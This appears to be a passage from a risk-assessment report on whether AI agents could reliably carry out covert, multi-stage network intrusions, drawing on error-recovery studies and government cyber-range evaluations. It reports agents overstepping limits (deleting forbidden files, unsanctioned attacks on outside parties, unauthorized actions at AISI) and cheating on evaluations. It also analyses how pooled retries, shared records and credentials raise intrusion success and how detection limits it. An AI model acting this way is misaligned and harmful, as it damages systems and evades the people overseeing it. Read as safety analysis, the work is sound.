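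The average is also a poor guide to the risk for any particular target. If an agent completes 26% of tasks at four times its horizon, each such task might have a 26% chance of success, or the agent might reliably complete about a quarter of them and always fail the rest. METR's results suggest something in between. The agent's low average would give very little protection to a company whose network it can handle, while a company whose network is beyond the agent is much safer than the average suggests.

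Some situations make nearly every model fail. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) studied 14 fast models that choose actions without long deliberation, and collected 53,382 errors in which a model had all the facts right but picked the wrong action. If errors fell at random, 16% of them would be in situations where at least half of the models failed. The actual share was 56%, and all 14 models failed in 141 situations. GPT-6.1, which does deliberate, chose correctly in 88% of all the situations tested but in only 40% of those 141. An intruder whose model fails at a step may therefore not get past it by switching to another model.

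### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Differences between tasks make long chains more feasible than the product formula implies, but a model's earlier mistakes within a run could make them less feasible. The model works from its context, the record of everything that has happened in the run so far, including those mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues designed a very simple task to isolate this effect. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the product formula, that corresponds to a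 success rate of about 95% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy, which means the model became less accurate as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models lose accuracy over long tasks because of the length of the context or because of the past mistakes in it. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as susceptible to it as smaller ones. The researchers attribute this effect to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

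Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also allowed much longer chains within a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, which by the product formula implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much easier than breaking into a network, but the result shows that models can achieve a low error rate per step when the steps are simple and the plan is given.

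Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks. They read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) resembled self-conditioning. For instance, an agent might keep rewording a search that had already failed. The researchers acknowledge that judging whether individual steps in such tasks are correct is subjective.

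Later work suggests that reasoning does not fully remove the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong attempts at a hard problem, then asked them to solve it. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20%, and the new answers resembled the wrong ones in structure, even when the models were told that the earlier attempt was incorrect. The strongest models lost the least accuracy. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, seeing one wrong attempt lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%, while the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 18.8%. On another competition, GPT-5 did slightly better after seeing a wrong attempt.

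The two findings may be compatible. In the adding task, a model that reasons can work out each new sum without looking at how it got the earlier ones. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the wrong attempt was an answer to the same question the model had to solve, so the model could follow its reasoning. An intrusion would probably involve both situations. Trying a key on a tenth machine doesn't depend much on what went wrong on the third, but a mistaken belief about the network's layout could mislead an agent for the rest of the run.

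A record of an error can even help an agent that acts on the world. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined 319 moments at which an agent had just saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there with the history unchanged, 50% of the next few entries ended up correct. When the researchers falsified the history to show the agent saving the right value, the figure fell to 44%, because the plan itself still contained the error. A truthful note that identified the mistake and supplied the right value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

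The cleaner history made results worse, whereas simple self-conditioning would predict an improvement. The benefit of the truthful note is harder to apply to real misuse, because the researchers who wrote it knew the right answer, while an agent on its own has to find its mistake first.

Agents often recover from their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at runs in which an agent had already recovered from one error and then made another. Agents recovered from 57% of these later errors without help. The rate was 76% when the new error was of the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% when it was of a different type. These figures may somewhat overstate how often agents recover in general, because an agent that has recovered once is probably working on a task where recovery is possible. Still, even moderate recovery rates make an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If an agent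 makes an error at 5% of its steps and recovers from 57% of those errors, only about 2% of its steps lead to an error it can't recover from. Its chance of completing a 32-step chain is then 50%, compared with 19% if it never recovered.

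## Why long tasks fail, and when agents recover

Premise 4 is that agents seldom recover from errors. The agents in *When to Intervene?* recovered from about half of all their errors, which counts against the premise, but other researchers have measured rates below a third. Much of the difference comes from which errors each team counted and what it accepted as a recovery.

### Recoverable and fatal errors

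An error is recoverable if some sequence of actions available to the agent still leads to its goal, and fatal if none does. A mistyped password is normally recoverable, but deleting the only copy of a file the agent has to deliver is fatal.

A run can fail because an error was irreversible or because the agent never corrected a recoverable one, and a success rate doesn't show which. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined which errors were recoverable. They had ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) attempt tasks such as handling a phone customer's request, and saved the state of the simulated system just after each of 129 errors. They fixed 57 of the errors using actions the agent was permitted to take. For another 15, they proved from the system's code that no available action could undo the damage. They couldn't determine whether the remaining 57 were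 recoverable.

They also followed 30 runs state by state to see when an error could no longer be fixed. In the nine cases where they could identify that moment, it was when the agent made the error. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. Delay therefore rarely made a fixable error unfixable in these simulations. It matters more on a defended network, where somebody may notice the error and block the agent before it can fix it.

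Whether an error is fatal also depends on the goal. An agent that has to update a particular server fails if it destroys that server, but an intruder who wants any copy of a customer database may be able to find another.

### What goes wrong in long runs

In early 2026, researchers attributed the lack of reported fully autonomous cyberattacks to agents' unreliability over long sequences of actions. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. People therefore split operations into smaller tasks and made the main decisions themselves. In an intrusion that one AI developer disclosed in November 2025, the developer's models did 80% to 90% of the work and humans intervened only at critical points.

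Irrelevant commands mostly result from earlier problems. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 transcripts of agents writing software, working in a computer's command line or analysing biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and AI judges sorted 6,967 mistakes by type. Bad actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of the mistakes, but only about a third of these bad actions were new errors. The rest followed from something that had gone wrong earlier. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning.

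*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that agents lose track of their work. In the first, the record of the run outgrows the context, and the software drops or shortens the early part. In the second, the information is still in the context, but the agent no longer acts on it. One agent, told not to touch sensitive system files, later wrote and ran a script that deleted one.

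Both kinds of loss could hinder an intruder. Several reports come from penetration testing, in which people or agents attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. *MazeRunner* (2026) lists forgotten passwords among the reasons agents fail at it. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes an agent that confused its own machine with the target and searched the wrong one. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), some agents completed individual stages but lost what they had learned before they could use it in the next.

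Some failures come from poor judgement. The same paper describes agents that committed to one line of attack before looking around, and so missed easier ones. In *MazeRunner*, some agents made the opposite mistake and abandoned a workable route after finding it. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, attributes some failures to agents that settle on early assumptions and never revise them.

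Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested whether forgetting or poor judgement limits agents more. They compared two generations of a penetration-testing agent on three practice machines. The older one, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, solved one machine, and the newer one, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three in every run that counted. They then gave both systems an extra memory of what they had already examined, and neither did better. In the older system's failed runs, the agent already had the evidence it needed but did not act on it.

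The newer system failed in a similar way on a fourth, longer target, this time with Claude Opus 5. All three runs used up their budget of 60 decisions without getting in. The agent kept dividing the same parts of the system into ever smaller investigations, rather than repeating work it had forgotten. In two of the runs, the final record contained no attempt to exploit anything it had found. Three runs is a small sample, and the practice machines have published solutions that the models may have seen in training. Still, the results suggest that better notes alone would not have got these agents further.

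Agents also stop too early. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, traced 619 failed runs of office and household computer tasks to their root causes. Errors about when to end the task accounted for 23.5% of the failures, execution errors for 19.1%, and planning and perception errors for the remaining 57.3%. *Staying on the Attack Path* also reports agents declaring success too soon.

These causes matter more as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by adding subtasks and found that the success of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 held up at first and then dropped sharply. Around the drop, failures changed from local errors that the agent could repair to errors that derailed the whole run. The researchers blame planning in particular, because later steps build on an early wrong plan and make it hard to reverse. Both models are now well behind the best, so the lengths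 at which they broke down are out of date. But the runs on the longer penetration-testing target show that much newer models can still get stuck on planning.

### How often agents recover

Recovery rates are highest when every local error is counted. In *When to Intervene?*, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%), typically within two or three steps. An error here can be as small as typing into the wrong field, and recovery means correcting it, whether or not the agent finishes the task. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%, so this ability has improved between generations.

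Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error. When they recovered from only some errors, they completed 18%, about the same as when they recovered from none, since one remaining error could still block the task.

Rahman and colleagues used a stricter measure. They counted a step as a mistake only if it led the task away from any path that could still solve it, and counted a run as recovered only if the agent solved the task in the end. By this measure, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the first mistake. The researchers call their findings on recovery directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of their work.

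Agents recover least often from errors that produce no visible sign. When Dokme and colleagues restarted 12 models just after an error, the best, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs, and in 27% when given a plan for repairing the error. Most of the other models were small and did far worse. Telling most models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference.

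These percentages understate what an intruder could do, for two reasons. First, they include errors that nobody could have fixed. On errors with a demonstrated fix, the best model completed 54% of recoveries when it had a plan. That figure excludes one of the three test environments, where the strongest models did not run. Second, a complete recovery required the agent to finish the task and, where there was a customer, to tell them about the mistake. An intruder would have no reason to tell the customer.

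An agent may not need to repair an error to complete its task. In that remaining environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. An employer would object to such errors, but an intruder can ignore any that don't block the goal or attract attention.

Hu and colleagues restarted agents from their own failed runs, at points up to 25 steps after the error that caused the failure, without telling them about the error. GPT 5.5 did best, but even from its best restart point it completed only 25.5% of tasks in three tries. Recognising the error helped little. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent recognised the error and 12.2% in runs where it did not. Agents often identified a problem but did not fix its effects.

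This test is harsh by design because Hu and colleagues drew the errors only from failed runs, leaving out every error that an agent had corrected the first time. It therefore shows what happens when an error has already proved hard to repair. Half of the errors took at least 17 steps to become visible, and by then the agent had built a good deal of further work on them.

So premise 4 holds for one kind of error but not another. Agents recover from roughly half of their local errors, usually within a few steps, but from far fewer of the errors that change the course of a task or stay hidden. How much this would hamper an intruder depends on how quickly errors become apparent during an intrusion.

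### Work that is cheap to check

Feedback from the environment can make up for an agent's failure to notice its mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' transcripts, software-engineering agents overlooked the error in their own reasoning in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake and a passing test confirmed the repair. Command-line agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had no comparable way to check whether a repair had worked. The software that ran the agents made less difference than the feedback.

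Consistent with this pattern, METR found in early 2026 that agents do best where progress is easy to verify, such as in rewriting existing programs, making programs faster and discovering vulnerabilities. One of its tests, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the source code. This can take a person weeks, but the agent can find errors by comparing what the two programs do. METR also based the finding on eight open-ended challenges, from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, and on what AI companies told it about their internal use of agents.

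In an intrusion, testing credentials gives immediate feedback, so an agent with a hundred keys can try them all without judging which are likely to work. METR also lists finding a flaw in a program as work that is easy to check. But the agent may never learn whether anyone has noticed it, and it gets no prompt feedback on whether it has chosen the right system to move to or whether waiting would be better.

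Simple execution errors are therefore much less of a problem in an intrusion than in other long tasks, because the agent can see that a command was rejected and try again. Loss of state handicaps an agent that relies on its own context, but ordinary software can keep a list of machines reached and keys found. Lovelace and colleagues' newer system stored its findings in a database and started each model call with a fresh context. Poor judgement is as much of a problem in an intrusion as in other long tasks, and so is stopping early, unless another run continues from where the last one stopped.

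Agents sometimes skip even easy checks. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports that models declared credentials valid because they had the right format, without testing them. Feedback also comes too late if the error is fatal. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their transcripts, and the task required none of them. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. In one run, the agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment. An agent that acted this carelessly during an intrusion could easily destroy the access it depended on.

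### Repeated attempts

Recovery within a run is one way to overcome an error, and starting again is another. By the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, an agent that succeeds 3 times in 10 succeeds at least once in ten tries with probability

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%.

METR's logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts a 30% chance of completing a task of about 50 hours, but this extrapolates beyond the longest task in METR's suite.

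Repeating a task helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to choose among several attempts at the same task. On one set of command-line tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for single attempts. On a set of software bugs, the success rate rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%. An intruder often doesn't need such a model, because trying a key on a database shows whether it works.

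Repeating the whole run is still hopeless if each run has to pass many difficult stages. If an agent has a 1% chance of passing each of ten stages, and any failure ends the run, it completes all ten with probability 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. With seven hundred such agents, each working alone from the start, the chance that any of them finishes is still negligible.

### Pooled attempts

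The result changes completely if agents can share their progress. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt gets through a given stage, and let *n* be the number of attempts available there. All *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the successful agent passes on what it found, every agent can start the next stage from there. The intrusion then succeeds if at least one attempt succeeds at every stage. Its probability is the product of this expression over all the stages or, if *p* is the same at each of *m* stages,

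(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*m*.

The table gives the results for ten stages when each attempt has a 1% chance.

| Attempts available per stage | Chance of passing one stage | Chance of passing all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01^10 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 94% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 99% |

A stage with a 1% chance of success takes 100 attempts on average, so the agents would need about 1,000 attempts for ten stages, rather than all 7,000 in the bottom row.

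Far fewer agents are needed when each one is better. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each of ten stages will pass them all about once in a thousand runs. If ten such agents work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is about 1%. If they share their progress, so that all of them move on when one passes a stage, the chance is 99%.

The gain comes from not having to start over, and it doesn't require more than one agent. A single agent that can recover from a failed stage by retrying it, without losing earlier progress, is as likely to succeed as a group with the same number of attempts. A group can work faster, though, because its members try different things at once. It can also give each stage to a fresh agent whose context is free of earlier mistakes.

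### Limits of repetition

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model share its weaknesses. If each stage has a 10% chance of containing an obstacle the model can never get past, its chance of completing ten stages is at most 0.9^10, or about 35%, no matter how many copies try. Earlier results on tasks that a model either always or never solves suggest that such obstacles are common, at least in long tasks.

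The recovery experiments also suggest that some failures persist despite help or repeated attempts. Dokme and colleagues found that all the models they tested failed to recover from 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, however much help the models had. In Hu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of its tasks at three of the six restart points, even with three tries at each. Lovelace and colleagues' three runs on the longer target all got stuck in much the same way, and a fourth run might well have done so too.

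Mixing models can help. *When to Intervene?* compared three models on desktop tasks where all three made errors. Among the tasks where at least one model recovered from all its errors, only one model did so in 53%, and all three did in 8%. Some of this is luck, because each model had only about one run per task. In the example above, adding a second model with an independent 10% rate of blind spots would raise the ceiling from 35% to 90%. Real models are less independent, because nearly all of them fail in some of the same situations. But a stage may have several ways through, and a model that always fails at one may succeed at another.

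Agents also need somewhere to share results before they can pool them. Companies often run agents in separate environments that they erase afterwards, so an agent that finds a working key has no obvious way to pass it to the next agent. By contrast, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had a shared message board. Isolating runs removes the benefit of pooling, even if it doesn't make each agent less capable.

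A shared record can spread mistakes as well as progress. If one agent reports a key as valid because it looks right, the others may waste attempts on a stage that no agent has passed. Mistaken beliefs about how the network is laid out or whether anyone is watching it matter more than mistaken claims that the next agent can test.

Each retry also gives someone another chance to notice. AISI discovered its agents' unsanctioned actions after its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. The earlier formula for shutdowns, *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*), gives the chance of completing each stage. If one failure in a thousand leads to a shutdown, agents with a 1% chance of success per attempt complete ten stages 39% of the time, even with unlimited attempts. If one failure in a hundred does, they complete all ten only 0.1% of the time. At that higher rate, agents with a 50% chance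 per attempt would still complete the ten stages 91% of the time, because they fail only about ten times in total.

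## How agents do in simulated intrusions

According to premise 2, covert, multi-stage misuse would take a skilled person at least several hours. The best evidence on this comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence. Ranges also show how often agents fail at the kind of task the argument is about, and whether they recover.

### Two test networks

AISI built the two ranges with the longest published record. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps and, according to The Decoder, passes through nine milestones, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and takes 7 steps. In both, the agent starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in from the internet.

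In March 2026, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. A month later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave an estimate of 20 hours. Either estimate amounts to two or three days' work for a specialist, so premise 2 is about right for taking over a small company network.

The first 22 steps account for about 6 of the 14 hours, or 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten for about 8 hours, or 48 minutes each. An intruder who wants something they can reach by step 22 therefore has less than half the work of one who wants the whole network.

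### From two steps to all 32

The March study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each run had a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps of The Last Ones on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run, which had a larger budget, reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and none got past the third.

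Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of steps agents completed by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and the study found no plateau. The person running the agent needed no technical skill to get this gain.

Finishing the attack just by using more tokens would have been expensive, though. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. If each further tenfold increase added another six steps, it would have needed several hundred times as many tokens to average all 32. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85, so the longer run would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

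A better model improved results under the same limit of 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs, with an average of 22 steps. It failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack such equipment.

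GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, and dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts its initial success rate at 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

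The most recent scores on The Last Ones are from July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reports that the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and that the two best completion rates were 6 and 7 runs in 10. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release it for public download, averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten runs.

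Within five months, the best completion rate on a 20-hour intrusion rose from zero to about two in three. In July, agents still often failed The Last Ones, as Premise 1 claims, but they did not "almost certainly fail" it.

### Single skills and whole attacks

Agents are much more reliable when a task tests one skill. AISI also has a suite of narrower cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. Six of these tasks would take an expert 8 to 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed a 2.5-million-token limit. Six tasks is a small sample, and only a few people have been timed on them.

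General time horizons predict the cyber range results better for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Depending on the curve, that implies a success rate of 30% to 45% on a 20-hour task, but Opus 4.6 completed The Last Ones in none of its ten runs. Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, which implies a success rate of 42% or more. That fits its results reasonably well, since it completed 3 of 10 runs and later 6 of 10. An attack in which each step depends on the previous one may be harder than its length suggests, at least for a model that lacks one of the necessary skills.

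### A harder network

In the autumn, AISI tested agents on a much more secure range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) review the design.

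GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The head of AISI wrote that he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

Twelve successes in twelve runs don't establish perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But even 78% would be very high for a multi-step attack. If the attack had 32 equally difficult steps, the agent would need to complete each one more than 99% of the time, counting successful retries. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, so its record may somewhat overstate its ability.

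The run times are also relevant to premise 4. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, while its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The slower runs still succeeded, which they would not have done if errors usually ended a run. This suggests that the agents lost time to dead ends and then found a way around them. AISI's account supports this reading. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

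Finding new flaws in well-made software is still hard for the same generation of models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, covers challenges on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used programs, but it left most of the "Medium" and "Hard" challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category, "Elite". A network like Zero Energy can have many routes through it, and an agent needs only one, but the agent may not get through if the only way forward is through one well-secured program.

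### What the averages hide

Treating the average share of steps an agent completes as its chance of getting each step right can greatly underestimate how often it completes a chain. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, and completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs. If its chance of getting each step right were 69%, the step-product formula would put its chance of completing all 32 at about six in a million.

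The mistake is to treat the average as a success rate per step. A run that stops at step 10 didn't fail at the 22 steps after it, because it never tried them. Suppose instead that an agent passes each step with the same probability *p* and stops at the first one it can't pass. The average number of steps it completes out of 32 is then

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*).

An average of 22 requires *p* to be about 97.6%, which gives a 46% chance of completing the whole attack. The table shows the same calculation for other models, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

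| Model | Average steps | Completion rate the formula predicts | Runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Two best US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Every model finished less often than the formula predicts. Any one of these gaps could be luck, but together the formula predicts about 25 completions in 50 runs and there were 17, which would be unusual by chance. (This assumes that the average of 28.5 steps belongs to the two models with the best completion rates.)

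The gap makes sense if a few steps are much harder than the rest and come late in the attack. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have stopped after about 18 steps on average. With a constant *p*, they would have stopped after about 13. An agent that always passed every step except the nineteenth, which it passed 30% of the time, would finish 30% of its runs and average 22.2 steps, almost exactly matching the published figures. Real runs were surely less regular, but a single hard step explains the figures better than 32 equally hard ones.

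The obstacle's position matters as much as its difficulty, because the same average number of steps can occur with very different chances of a complete intrusion. If the obstacle were the second step instead of the nineteenth, an average of 22 steps would mean that about two-thirds of runs finished.

Running out of tokens could also explain part of the gap, because an agent still making progress at 100 million tokens counts as having stopped. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined how five models' performance on The Last Ones changed near that limit. Three were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low number of steps, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high number that was still short of 32. For that version, at least, a larger budget would probably not have made many of the failed runs succeed.

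GLM-5.2, another Chinese model that anyone can download, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then got stuck. AISI points out that such a record doesn't show whether the model lacks the technical skill for the next step or is unable to keep a long plan going.

Which explanation is right matters for the argument from unreliability. If agents fail because they lose the thread of long operations, each added step makes failure more likely, in line with premise 3. If they fail because they can't do a particular step, adding easy steps barely lowers their chance of success, and a new model that can do the hard step may suddenly finish most of its runs. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and GPT-6 Astra had no recorded failures, which looks more like the second case.

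Both kinds of failure occurred in tests of earlier models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June benchmark built on several realistic networks, reports that agents missed less visible ways into a network, had trouble with long chains of actions once inside, and got very different results from run to run. A model that gets stuck on one run and succeeds on the next isn't simply missing a skill, so repeated attempts can overcome at least some of the obstacles.

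### Starting with a valid credential

A company's own agent would start from a better position than the agents in these tests. AISI's ranges skip the first stage of an outside attack, in which the attacker learns what the company exposes to the internet and then breaks in, for example by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in a public website. But according to *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking*, the agent on The Last Ones still starts without credentials, so it has to find or steal its first password.

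An agent with a valid credential can skip that as well. It may also need less initial searching, because it has learned from its ordinary work which systems exist. It must still complete all the later stages, from testing what else the credential gives access to through to reaching the goal.

The benefit of this head start depends on which steps it removes. If Mythos Preview had the same 97.6% chance of completing each step of The Last Ones, skipping the first eight would raise its chance of finishing from 46% to 56%. If its main difficulty was a single obstacle around step 19, skipping the first eight would leave its completion rate at about 30%, but a credential that got it past the obstacle would let it finish nearly every time.

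An ordinary employee's password probably helps an agent less than one might expect, because it mostly lets the agent skip early steps that agents already do well. Even GLM-5.2 got through the first seven quickly. The early steps are also short. On the 14-hour estimate, an agent that started after step 22 would still have eight hours of expert work left. *AgentCyberRange* likewise found that agents struggled after gaining entry, and a basic credential doesn't remove that later work.

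An administrator's key, by contrast, may give control of most of the network at once, which is the goal of the whole attack in The Last Ones. The 20-hour estimate therefore applies to an intruder that starts with almost nothing. Premise 2 can fail completely for an agent whose permissions already cover the target, as the PocketOS agent's permissions did.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether the agent can turn a narrow permission into a wider one. In July 2026, AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its own research platform. They found a previously unknown mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. So even a real system run by security-conscious engineers can contain the kind of weakness that an agent with limited access would need. Because staff directed the search, the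 exercise doesn't show that an agent would have found and used the flaw by itself.

### Easier than a real network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. It can scan every machine and try thousands of passwords without being blocked. Zero Energy has stronger protections, but no security team monitored it either. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, and could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one.

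Agents can retry without penalty on a cyber range, and much of their success may depend on this. On a monitored network, a 15-hour run with many dead ends gives defenders 15 hours to notice it. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

The designers of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses, so a complete route was certain to exist. On a real network, an agent could spend days looking for a route that isn't there. A planted route can also make a range harder than a real network in one respect, because an agent that can't follow it may have no alternative, while a real company often has several unintended weaknesses. In Zero Energy, agents found routes that AISI had not planted, which answers much of the objection about planted routes, but Zero Energy is only one network.

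Some features of the tests probably make the scores too low. Each agent worked alone and could not pass its progress to another run. Most models would have completed more steps with a budget above 100 million tokens, and people attempting a particular attack could give the agent better tools than AISI did.

AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes a completed run harder to interpret than it looks. An agent that cheats fails at the intended task but still shows a skill that an intruder needs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its exploits in METR's tests.

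AISI's scores measure what agents can do when told to attack. For the closed models, AISI also had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards were active but didn't stop it from attacking. An agent that turned to misuse on its own would not have that instruction, and it might have to keep doing its authorized work at the same time.

An agent told to attack one target may also attack others. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another AI model simulated an entire cyber evaluation, including the outside world. GPT-6 Astra was prompted only to complete the evaluation, but it also attacked simulated outside parties, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI ran these tests after its July incident, which began in runs on its cyber ranges.

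## What staying unnoticed adds

Premise 5 is that mistakes reduce an agent's chances of success more when it has to stay hidden. AISI could not test this on its simulated networks because nobody was defending them. How much the need to hide lowers an agent's chances depends on what it has to hide and for how long.

### What "getting away with it" means

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* frames the question as whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm "without being caught". That phrase can mean any of four things:

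- Nobody notices that anything is wrong.
- Somebody notices the misuse but can't tell who or what is behind it.
- Somebody notices, but nobody stops the misuse before it reaches its goal.
- The misuse survives a deliberate search by people who suspect it is there.

Many kinds of misuse succeed if they finish before anyone stops them. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and no defender could have reacted in that time. Human thieves profit in the same way. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models, and they had spent a substantial amount of its credits by the time METR found out (METR, 2026).

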